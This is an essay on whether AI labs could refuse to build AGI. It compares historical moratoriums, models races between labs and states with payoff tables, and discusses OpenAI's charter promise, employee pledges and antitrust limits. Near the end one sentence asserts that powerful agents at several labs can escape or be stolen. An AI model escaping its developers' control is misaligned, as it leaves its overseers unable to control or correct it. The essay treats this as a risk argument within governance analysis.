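The halt is under more strain now. In October 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. In February 2026 an American official accused China of holding a secret test in 2020, which China denied. None of the five powers had openly resumed explosive testing by early 2026. The American nuclear weapons agency has estimated that the United States would need six to ten months to conduct a simple explosion and two to three years for one with full scientific instruments.

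### Antarctic mining

In 1988 the countries that govern Antarctica agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining there under strict conditions. Australia and France refused to ratify it, and without them it couldn't take effect. In 1991 the same countries adopted the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, which took effect on 14 January 1998. Its Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

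People often describe this as a ban until 2048, but it has no expiry date. What changes in January 2048 is how countries can amend it. Until then, a change needs the agreement of every consultative party (a country with a vote on how Antarctica is run). After that date, any one of them can call a review conference, which would have to take these steps to allow mining:

1. A majority of all parties must adopt the change, including three quarters of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991. That means at least 20 of them.
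2. Three quarters of the consultative parties must then ratify it, including all 26 of the original ones, so any of those 26 can block it.
3. A binding set of rules on mining must already be in force, with an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable.

If nobody calls a conference, the ban continues.

The protocol allows any party to leave, with two years' notice, if a conference adopts a change that still hasn't taken effect after three years. The negotiators added this option after the United States objected to an earlier draft. Even if a conference adopted a change on the first possible day, no country could leave this way before January 2053, and a country whose proposed change was voted down couldn't use this option at all.

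A lab could copy much of the Antarctic protocol, which sets a default, states a condition for reopening the question, names who decides whether that condition is met, and makes an impatient member wait years. The founders' clause for the coding company is similar, but the Antarctic version has an advantage because the 26 parties that guard it are states, which won't go bankrupt or be replaced by someone from a rival.

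This example is limited because hardly anyone has wanted to mine in Antarctica. Ice about two kilometres thick covers most of the continent, and oil and minerals are far cheaper to extract elsewhere. Russia has carried out seismic surveys in the surrounding seas, which it describes as science but critics call prospecting. If someone found a cheaply accessible deposit worth trillions of dollars, the ban would face its first serious test.

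### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed and a right-handed form. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, but some scientists wanted to. A participant at a 2018 workshop organised by the US National Science Foundation recalled that none of the 80 or 90 specialists there thought it was a bad idea (The Scientist, *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*). The next year the foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million in total for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

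In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should build mirror bacteria. They explained that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might not be able to digest them. Most of the scientists had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported that Kate Adamala, for example, had worked towards mirror cells.

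They proposed that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges" that these wouldn't pose extraordinary dangers. They also named earlier steps to prevent, including producing a complete mirror genome or enough mirror proteins to build a cell. A laboratory would know if it was about to take one of those steps, whereas a lab that keeps improving general AI models may not know when it is about to build AGI. The proposal would still allow research on individual mirror molecules because it has medical uses and the molecules can't reproduce.

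The warning has had some effect. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, according to Think Global Health. A German government advisory committee on biological safety examined the analysis and supported its main findings, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Institut Pasteur, the US National Academies and the University of Manchester have held meetings or talks on the risks, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

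The strongest official step so far came on 20 July 2026, when the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. A research institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy doesn't outlaw privately funded work, and it says that stopping such research throughout the United States would need further legislation. Purely computational research is mostly exempt. No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which also describes scientists as divided over a ban.

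It isn't clear whether anyone is still trying to create mirror life. Two of the scientists behind the warning wrote for Think Global Health in 2025 that they knew of nobody who still had it as a long-term goal. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell, and that some scientists may pursue it despite the risks. Both accounts could be true if those laboratories have since dropped that goal.

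Kalra and colleagues also recommend that the United States commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. Anthropic took the opposite position on AI in 2026, when it stopped promising to pause if careless rivals kept going. The positions differ partly because building a mirror bacterium wouldn't protect a country from someone else's, whereas many people at AI labs believe that building AGI first would give them some protection, or at least some influence.

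### Four shorter cases

| What people gave up | How the restraint began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | The United States ended its programme in 1969. A 1972 treaty banned the weapons worldwide but provided no inspectors | The Soviet Union signed, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Russia admitted the programme in 1992 |
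| Commercial whaling | In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season, with a review by 1990 | The limits stayed at zero. Norway and Iceland have hunted whales under formal objections. Japan hunted under an exemption for research until it left the commission in 2019 |
| Heritable editing of human embryos | Dozens of countries prohibit it. Since 2015 Congress has stopped the US drug regulator from considering trials | In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2025 several start-ups began working towards edited babies |
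| Nuclear power in Germany | In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the government ordered the oldest reactors shut for three months | Parliament voted that June to phase out nuclear power. The last three reactors closed in April 2023 |

The ban on biological weapons had the weakest enforcement and the worst breach, a Soviet programme that lasted about two decades and employed tens of thousands of people. Even a breach that large can stay hidden if the work looks like ordinary medical research. South Africa also developed biological weapons in secret during the 1980s, according to Think Global Health.

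Embryo editing is the case to watch for anyone interested in AGI, because demand for it is growing. In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee said that genome editing should be allowed only "without enacting modifications for descendants" (UN News, 2015). For years the main obstacles were that the technique was unsafe and that few respectable scientists wanted to use it on babies. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium, which suggests that they no longer trusted informal restraint. By late 2025 one embryo-editing start-up, Preventive, had raised about $30 million, with Sam Altman among its backers.

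### Comparing the cases

The judgements in this table are rough, and nuclear testing has two rows because its two halts ended up so differently.

| Case | How much anyone wanted it | Could outsiders see a breach? | Who could break it | If nobody acted | How hard restarting was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Strongly, for research; little money yet | Hardly | Many laboratories | The pause held until the meeting | Easy |
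| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Very strongly | Yes, except small underground tests | The three powers; France had never joined | The halt continued, but any of the three could end it at will | Under eight weeks for the Soviet Union |
| Nuclear tests since the 1990s | Less, because of simulations | Yes, except very small tests | The nuclear powers | The halt continues | Six months to three years for the United States |
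| Antarctic mining | Very little so far | Yes | A few dozen countries | The ban stays | Very hard legally, and nobody has a mine there |
| Mirror bacteria | A few laboratories did | Probably not before it was too late | Very few now, more later | No federal money in the US; few laws | Nobody has built one, and doing so would probably take at least ten years |
| Biological weapons | Strongly, in a few states | Hardly | Many states and perhaps some groups | The ban stays | Fairly easy for a country that makes vaccines |
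| Commercial whaling | Moderately, in a few countries | Fairly easily | Any country with whaling ships | The limits stay at zero | Easy with ships and crews |
| Embryo editing | Weakly at first, now more | Only if someone announces it or talks | Many fertility clinics | The ban stays in most countries that have one | Easy; the tools are ordinary |
| German nuclear power | Strongly by its operators; many voters opposed it | Yes | A few companies | Reactors could restart after three months | Easy in 2011, nearly impossible after dismantling |

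Restraint broke down most clearly in two cases where powerful governments badly wanted the technology: Soviet biological weapons and the nuclear tests of 1961. The weapons program was hard to detect, but the nuclear tests went ahead even though they were obvious, so being able to detect a breach isn't enough to prevent one. By contrast, nobody has mined Antarctica, though there hasn't been much reason to.

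The whaling ban shows how much the default can matter when opinion is divided. The ban began with a review scheduled for 1990, as a pause might, but raising the catch limits takes a three-quarters majority in the International Whaling Commission, and the countries that want whaling have never had one. The ban can therefore stay in force without members agreeing that it is right. The commission can't stop a country from leaving, though, and Japan left after losing another vote in 2018.

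The German reactors shut down after Fukushima were due to restart by default, but they stayed shut. The government had extended their operating lives months before the accident, so it reversed its policy within a year. Matthew Barnett used the case as a warning that short pauses can become permanent. They can, but Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement and an earlier plan to phase out nuclear power, so the accident allowed an existing majority to get the policy it wanted. A pause in AI would be more likely to become permanent in a country where many voters already wanted it to.

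Nine rows are too few to support precise rules, and several features tend to occur together. For example, the restraints with the fewest breaches often covered things that few people wanted, so in those cases nobody can tell whether the design of the ban made any difference. The two halts in nuclear testing are the best comparison available, because the activity and most of the countries were the same. But demand, detection and world politics all changed between them, so even this comparison can't isolate one cause.

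### How far the cases apply to AGI

Some people, including Sharpe (2025) in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, argue that AGI isn't inevitable because humanity has turned down dangerous technologies before. One such case is enough to refute the claim that people always build what they can, but it doesn't show how likely restraint is.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, but cautions that many need further investigation. These cases don't show how likely restraint is to succeed, because nobody has counted how many attempts were made, including failed ones. 160 successes would make restraint common if people had seriously tried to resist 200 technologies, but rare if they had tried to resist 20,000.

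Maas thinks that people underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that were built are better known than those that were not. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he lists a proposed nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. He adds that historians may wrongly conclude that an abandoned technology could never have worked. The list of known cases is therefore probably too short, but some entries may not be examples of restraint. Maas writes that early electric cars declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, for example, but the electric cars' poor battery range probably mattered at least as much.

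The cases in the comparison have a similar problem, since they are well known partly because they are good stories about restraint. A search for broken moratoriums would have found less encouraging cases.

A more serious difficulty is that demand for mirror cells was weak. The grants for them came to nearly $4 million, while Anthropic's contracts for computing power average at least $45 billion a year, or more than $5 million an hour. A research budget isn't directly comparable to a commercial bill, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. The scientists who renounced mirror bacteria made a real sacrifice in giving up a career goal, but the founders of a lab that renounced AGI might each give up billions of dollars, and they would have to persuade investors to give up far more.

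It isn't true, though, that people have resisted only worthless technologies. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, looks for cases in which people had a large incentive to pursue a technology but held back out of concern for others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough values for three:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
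| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 |

These numbers are large enough to compare with AI, and they suggest that great value doesn't make a technology irresistible. But most of the benefit would have gone to the public. If somebody cools the planet, everyone gets the cooler weather whether they paid for it or not, so no company can make trillions of dollars from it. A drug company that had got a COVID-19 vaccine approved sooner would also have collected only a small part of what the world gained. An AI company, however, can charge customers for every task its model does. It expects to keep enough of AGI's value to repay its investors, who can replace managers who hold back unless the company's legal structure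 prevents it.

AI companies also earn money before they reach AGI. Maas observes that people have found it easier to abandon technologies that needed long development, had an uncertain payoff and had no profitable uses along the way. A half-finished mirror bacterium does nothing that separate mirror molecules couldn't do, so a scientist can stop there without losing a product. A company that sells coding agents earns money from every version, so stopping at any point means giving up the income from the next one. A comment under *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that it is much easier to get an economic return from AI than from nuclear power, because a company can train and release an AI system within a year. That probably makes it harder to win political support for strict rules.

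Maas names public aversion and control by a single institution as two more conditions that helped people renounce technologies in the past. He considers both weaker or absent for AI. No one person can cancel AGI the way a sole owner can cancel a programme.

### Weapons that governments badly wanted

One reply is that governments spent enormous sums on nuclear and biological weapons and believed that national survival was at stake, yet most countries have done without them. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so about three quarters of those programmes didn't end in a lasting arsenal.

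The nuclear record is better evidence than the Antarctic example, because at least some of these governments wanted the bomb very much. It also suggests that one developer can hold back even when others don't, which is encouraging for a lab that wants to refuse. But it is much less reassuring about the world as a whole, because if three quarters of AI developers refused to build AGI and the rest succeeded, AGI would still exist.

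The countries that gave up weapons could often get part of what they wanted in another way. West Germany and Japan had American protection. President Nixon gave up biological weapons when the United States already had thousands of nuclear ones, and the nuclear powers stopped testing when simulations could replace much of it. But the Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons and still decided it wanted biological ones, so a substitute makes restraint easier without guaranteeing it.

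For a lab, the obvious substitute for AGI is a business selling specialised systems. That might satisfy founders who want to cure diseases and make a good living. It would be much less attractive to investors who paid for a share of AGI or researchers who joined to build it, and the pressure to build general models would remain.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI and existential risk, draws a different lesson from nuclear weapons. In the discussion of Sharpe's essay, he supports international agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals but opposes NATO destroying all its weapons at once while Russia and China keep theirs. Similarly, he opposes an early American pause in AI without an international agreement because he expects it to shrink the United States' lead and leave less room for safety work later. A country loses much less from small unilateral cuts in its nuclear weapons,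 he argues, because it can give up many warheads and still deter an attack. A leading AI developer that stops for long has no similar surplus to rely on, because its older models lose value as its rivals improve theirs.

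## What becomes of one lab's refusal if its rivals carry on?

People who worried about careless developers started several of the AI companies now racing each other. In May 2015, seven months before they helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google had better do it first. In 2021, several OpenAI researchers who wanted more weight on safety left and started Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

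The same reasoning counts against refusing. If a careful lab stops, someone less careful will build AGI instead. This replacement argument has four premises:

1. If our lab stops, somebody else will build AGI at about the same time.
2. They will be less careful than we are.
3. By taking part we make the outcome safer, because we may get there first or influence whoever does.
4. Our taking part doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel that benefit.

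*Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a post on an AI safety forum, accepts that fear of a less careful lab can make building AGI more reasonable. But it says any lab that relies on this reason should name "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would make it consider stopping. That is a fair request, since evidence bears on each of the premises.

### How much one exit would slow the field

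If the leading lab stopped, its nearest rival would reach the same point a few months later, by Amodei's estimate of the gap. Progress at the frontier might not slow at all if the lab in third place stopped. In 2026, a commenter under *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* used an index that combines many tests of AI models and estimated that the developers he trusted least, including Meta and xAI, were two to five months behind the leader.

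An exit could also slow the field by removing research effort, depending on where the lab's people and chips go. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is four years away, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of total effort, and the departing lab did a quarter of the work. If nobody replaced that work, AGI would arrive about seven months late. If rivals took on enough of the lab's people and chips to replace half of it, the delay would be about three months.

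If one lab refused to build AGI, its rivals would probably make up for much of the lost work. Researchers can leave together, as OpenAI's nearly did in 2023. A lab that can't cancel its computing contracts would want to rent out the chips, most likely to other AI companies. Customers can move quickly too. After OpenAI announced in 2024 that it would block developers in China from using its models, Alibaba, Baidu and others offered those developers free usage to switch. Rivals can then spend the new revenue on training.

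A lab that refuses to build AGI can still stay open, though, and if it goes on selling specialised systems, it keeps some of its customers and staff from moving to its rivals. Even so, the first premise holds up well for any single lab, because one lab's refusal would probably delay AGI by months rather than decades.

### Whether the careful lab makes things safer

The second premise is harder to check, because each lab makes the judgement about the others. OpenAI's founders made it about Google, and Anthropic's made it about OpenAI. Companies do differ, as their widely varying scores on the White House commitments show. But competition also reduces those differences, as it did when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so a lab that keeps competing in order to be the careful one may become less careful as a result.

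Suppose all the same that a careful lab's AGI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and any other lab's 20%, and that only the first AGI built matters. If there are five evenly matched labs and one is careful, the overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20%, or 18%. If the careful lab leaves, the risk is 20%. Staying lowers the risk by two percentage points, but that benefit disappears if the extra competition makes the labs hurry enough to raise the 18% by a ninth. If the careful lab has an even chance of finishing first, staying cuts the risk from 20% to 15%, and hurrying would have to raise the 15% by a third to cancel the benefit. The replacement argument is therefore much stronger for a lab with a clear lead than for one of several evenly matched labs.

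There is some evidence that a leading lab's presence makes others hurry. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, managers at Google declared a "code red", and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, within ten weeks. But when Anthropic held back its first Claude model that year, another company started the rush instead.

A lab might also hope that others would follow its example. Within eight months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a similar policy, although governments were also asking for them. A policy takes a company little effort to write, and customers and officials would compare both companies with Anthropic, their competitor. Companies would have to give up much more to copy a refusal. When OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse, two recent graduates of Brown University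 released a replica six months later, and OpenAI then released the original. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive calls the original worry "misplaced".

The best case for staying is that the months of delay gained by leaving are nearly worthless, whereas a careful lab at the frontier can study the strongest models, show that safeguards are affordable, and take part when governments write rules. The best case for leaving is that every lab can make this argument, and can keep making it, because there will always be somebody less careful. Both cases can be right, since the argument for staying can be correct for each lab separately and still keep all of them building even if all of them would prefer to stop.

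### Two labs and two beliefs about risk

A small example shows how such a trap works and how the labs could escape it. Labs A and B each decide whether to build AGI or hold back. Danger aside, each earns 60 from its existing products if both hold back. If one builds alone, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. If both build, competition leaves them with 40 each.

A catastrophe would lower each lab's payoff by a further 500, whoever caused it. The risk of catastrophe is r if one lab builds and 1.5r if both do, because two systems could then go wrong and there is less time to test them. If r is 2%, the expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

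| Risk of 2% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | −10, 90 |
| A builds | 90, −10 | 25, 25 |

A does better by building whether B holds back (90 instead of 60) or builds (25 instead of −10), and the same is true for B. So both build and get 25, although each would get 60 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each lab would gain by breaking it even if it trusted the other to keep it.

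Now suppose that both labs come to believe that r is 10%.

| Risk of 10% | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | −50, 50 |
| A builds | 50, −50 | −35, −35 |

A would rather hold back if B does, because 60 beats 50, but would still rather build if B builds, because −35 beats −50. Both holding back is now stable, but so is both building, and which one happens depends on how much they trust each other. At these payoffs, A should hold back if it is more than 60% confident that B will. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

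With everything else held fixed, the outcome depends on how high the labs believe the risk is. If they put it below 8%, each lab builds regardless of what the other does. Above 16%, neither builds, because the danger added by a second builder outweighs what that lab would gain. Between those figures, each lab does what it expects the other to do, and the higher the risk, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The confidence required is about 78% when the risk is 9%, but only about 7% when the risk is 15%.

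But the labs may disagree about the risk. If A believes it is 10% and B believes it is 2%, B will build regardless, and A, knowing this, will build too. A lab that wants its rivals to refuse too must therefore convince them both that AGI is dangerous and that the lab will keep its word.

### A model of two states

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to states and superintelligence. It sets out conditions under which a country would gain by keeping to a moratorium, whereas critics of a moratorium say that each country gains by defecting.

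In the model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing creates no risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so if W is 1 the winner takes everything. C is the harm a catastrophe does to each state, relative to the value of a safe win. σ is uncertainty about the technology, and when it is small, a slight advantage nearly decides the race.

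Let p be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ be the boost a state gets from racing while the other pauses. A state does best to pause, given that its rival pauses, if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))p − 1

It does best to pause even if its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)p − 1

For evenly matched rivals, p is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds for C.

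| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

These numbers are surprisingly low. In every row, someone should pause alone if they think losing control of superintelligence would be ten times as bad as winning safely would be good. Between the two thresholds, the states are in an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust.

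In the model, when one state is well ahead, the laggard has less reason to pause than the leader. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The leader should then pause whatever its rival does if C is above about 1.4, but the laggard should keep racing against a paused leader unless C is above about 3.6. If C is between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. This suggests that the AI companies furthest behind may be the hardest to persuade to pause.

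Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, and cite opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit, the new AI safety institutes and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. That evidence is thin, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and setting up an institute doesn't show that a government considers a catastrophe nine times as bad as a victory is good. They also acknowledge that the model has only two players and one round, treats each state as a single decision-maker, assumes both know the value of C, and ends the race when somebody wins. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition.

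A bigger problem for anyone interested in refusal is that "pausing" in the model means building slowly and perfectly safely. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18% of the time in the first row of the table.

Suppose the model is changed to describe a real refusal, in which a state that holds back can never win. Refusing alone is then never the best choice, however large C is, because the rival will win and run the same 15% risk anyway. Two states could still keep a joint refusal, but if they thought a world without superintelligence was worth no more than a safe loss, and the winner took everything, this would require C to be at least 5.7 instead of 1.6.

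This is the replacement argument in mathematical form. It depends on a second racer adding no risk, which is true in the two-state model because only one racer can win. In the example with labs A and B, a second builder raised the risk by half, which is why refusing alone could be right. A founder considering a lone refusal should therefore ask whether it would remove some danger or only change who causes it. In 2026, several labs are each running powerful agents that can escape or be stolen, so it seems likely that each extra lab adds at least some danger.

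### Five labs and thirty years

The odds that every lab refuses fall quickly as the number of labs grows beyond two. If each of five labs has an independent 50% chance of holding back for 30 years, the chance that all five do is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Even that is generous, because the small sample of past company promises suggested a 12% chance for one lab, which would make the chance for all five about one in 40,000. Each lab would need an 87% chance of holding back for the group to have an even chance.

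Independent mistakes make this worse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the step would do good. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic person decides for all, so the step will happen too often even though nobody is selfish or reckless.

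For example, suppose that building AGI would do harm of size 1, and that each lab's estimate of AGI's value is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Each lab then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that it should build. With five labs, the chance that at least one does is 58%. If one lab has ruled out building whatever its estimate, four are left, and the chance falls only to 50%.

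One remedy the philosophers discuss is to let the group decide. If the five labs built only when at least three of them thought it wise, the chance of a wrong decision to build would fall to 3%. The labs' errors are probably less independent than this calculation assumes, because their researchers read the same papers and move between companies, so both the curse and the gain from voting would be smaller. A rule that lets any one member block a step can also produce the opposite mistake, because the most pessimistic member then decides for everyone.

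Shared rules also help by linking the labs' choices. Suppose a common rule has a 40% chance of taking hold. Each lab has a 95% chance of holding back if it does, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each lab's overall chance of holding back is still 50%, but the chance that all five hold back is now 0.4 × 0.95⁵, or about 31%, ten times higher than before. A founder could therefore do more for a general refusal by making a common rule slightly more likely than by making one company's promise unbreakable.

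### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The details are left to case-by-case agreements, but the charter describes a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

Under this promise, the other project would still go on to build AGI. There would be one racer instead of two, and the company that stopped would be the laggard, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model the laggard keeps racing. But OpenAI would judge whether its rival was safe enough and close enough. If OpenAI thought it was just as close itself, the promise wouldn't apply. So the promise covers a race that OpenAI is losing to a company it admires, but not a close race between companies that distrust each other.

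The promise's legal standing is weak. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general required the new company to carry out its mission "using the principles" in the charter, according to Delaware News (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the company publish the charter and describes it as the principles the company will use. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the original plan, welcomed this as a renewed commitment but pointed out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally. An attorney general might still object if OpenAI openly ignored the charter, though a judge would have trouble deciding when a rival had become "value-aligned".

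In April 2026 Altman published new principles that omit the promise, as Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) noted. In them, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is closer to a joint pause than to yielding to a rival. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. In September Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm in its first annual report that it still stands by the promise, and to describe how it has prepared to keep it. A lab that meant to hand over its staff and chips within two years of a trigger would presumably have some plans to do so.

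### What employees can promise

Employees could also make promises that depend on each other. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers sign a pledge to stop work on advancing models for at least K months if at least N people at every frontier lab sign too. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish running totals for each lab without naming the labs, and would release the signers' names only once enough people at every lab had signed.

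The pledge suits an assurance game because nobody has to go first, and nobody stops unless enough others do. But every lab must reach N signatures before the pledge takes effect, so the least willing lab determines whether it does. The proposal lists seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching N signatures, the pledge would have only a 21% chance of taking effect.

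The proposal faces serious practical obstacles. The website would have to confirm where people work without alerting their employers. Foreign researchers on some American visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs, and Chinese researchers might face worse than dismissal. The proposal also leaves N and K blank and is still only asking for comments. Its author agreed with a commenter that time may be running out for a walkout to matter, since progress could come to depend more on computing power than on people. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would bring that shift closer.

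The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked only for the means to slow down and did not promise to halt under any conditions. According to their statement, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The Decoder reported considerable disagreement among the signers in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

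Because signing required so little of the signatories, the statement is weak evidence of what they would give up. It may still have been useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. Common knowledge can matter more than sacrifice in an assurance game, where two labs that would each hold back if the other did may both keep building because neither knows this about the other.

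### Antitrust law

Labs that want to hold back together face a legal difficulty, because competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete. A company can decide by itself not to build AGI, but if five companies agree not to, they risk breaking the Sherman Act, the 1890 American law against agreements in restraint of trade. European law also expressly covers agreements to limit "technical development".

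Saying that the agreement is for safety may not be enough to defend it in court. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence, because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for safety as well as price.

Authorities have also acted against agreements to hold technology back. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. A court might well treat AI labs differently, because they would be delaying something they believe could kill people rather than something that would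 help the public, but a cautious company lawyer wouldn't want to risk being the first to test this. OpenAI's promise to stop and assist could raise the same issue, because one leading company would be agreeing with another to stop competing.

Antitrust law leaves labs several ways to coordinate. Companies can usually lobby the government together for a rule that binds them all, even if the rule hurts their competitors. The Justice Department can announce that it doesn't plan to challenge a particular agreement. The Defense Production Act provides a defence against antitrust claims for certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements. Nearly all of these options involve the government, so even a voluntary agreement between labs may need its help.

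In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying officials to extend government reviews of new models to lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Information, and some of those competitors objected. The motive could be safety, since laggards may have the strongest reason to race. But market leaders also commonly want to burden their rivals, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive is at work.

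A lab can also reduce distrust without an agreement by publishing information about itself. OpenAI complained in November that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and gave this as a reason for publishing its models' perplexity. For a lab, publishing information is legally safer than exchanging it privately with competitors.

### How a leader might reassure its rivals

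A leading lab that holds back also has to persuade others that it is sincere. The closest work on this problem is about countries. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they wouldn't start a war to stop it from getting the technology. The paper assumes that the United States may well build such AI, and sets aside the option of not building it. But a lab that promises not to exploit its lead, or not to resume work, has much the same problem.

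The leader could send costly signals. It can promise in public, for instance, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. It can also take steps that make breaking the promise very difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. A lab could, for example, put its model weights in a trust or give up its chips.

Patell and Guest describe two reasons why signals may fail. The power shift problem is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to someone who has powerful AI. If a lab pledged to forfeit $10 billion if it built AGI, and AGI was worth trillions, the pledge would reassure nobody. The type shift problem is that the people in charge can change, or change their minds, so even proof of the founders' sincerity is weak evidence of how the lab will act in 2045. Damage to reputation is also a weak penalty here. American voters may not punish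 a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a lab's customers seem even less likely to punish it for breaking one to a competitor.

Rivals may not need complete reassurance, though. Patell and Guest point out that rivals who are unsure what the United States can do, or wants to do, need only enough confidence to stay below the point at which they would act, which was 60% confidence in the example with a 10% risk. They add that restraint may only have to last until the situation changes, but that is less help to a lab that wants its refusal to last for decades.

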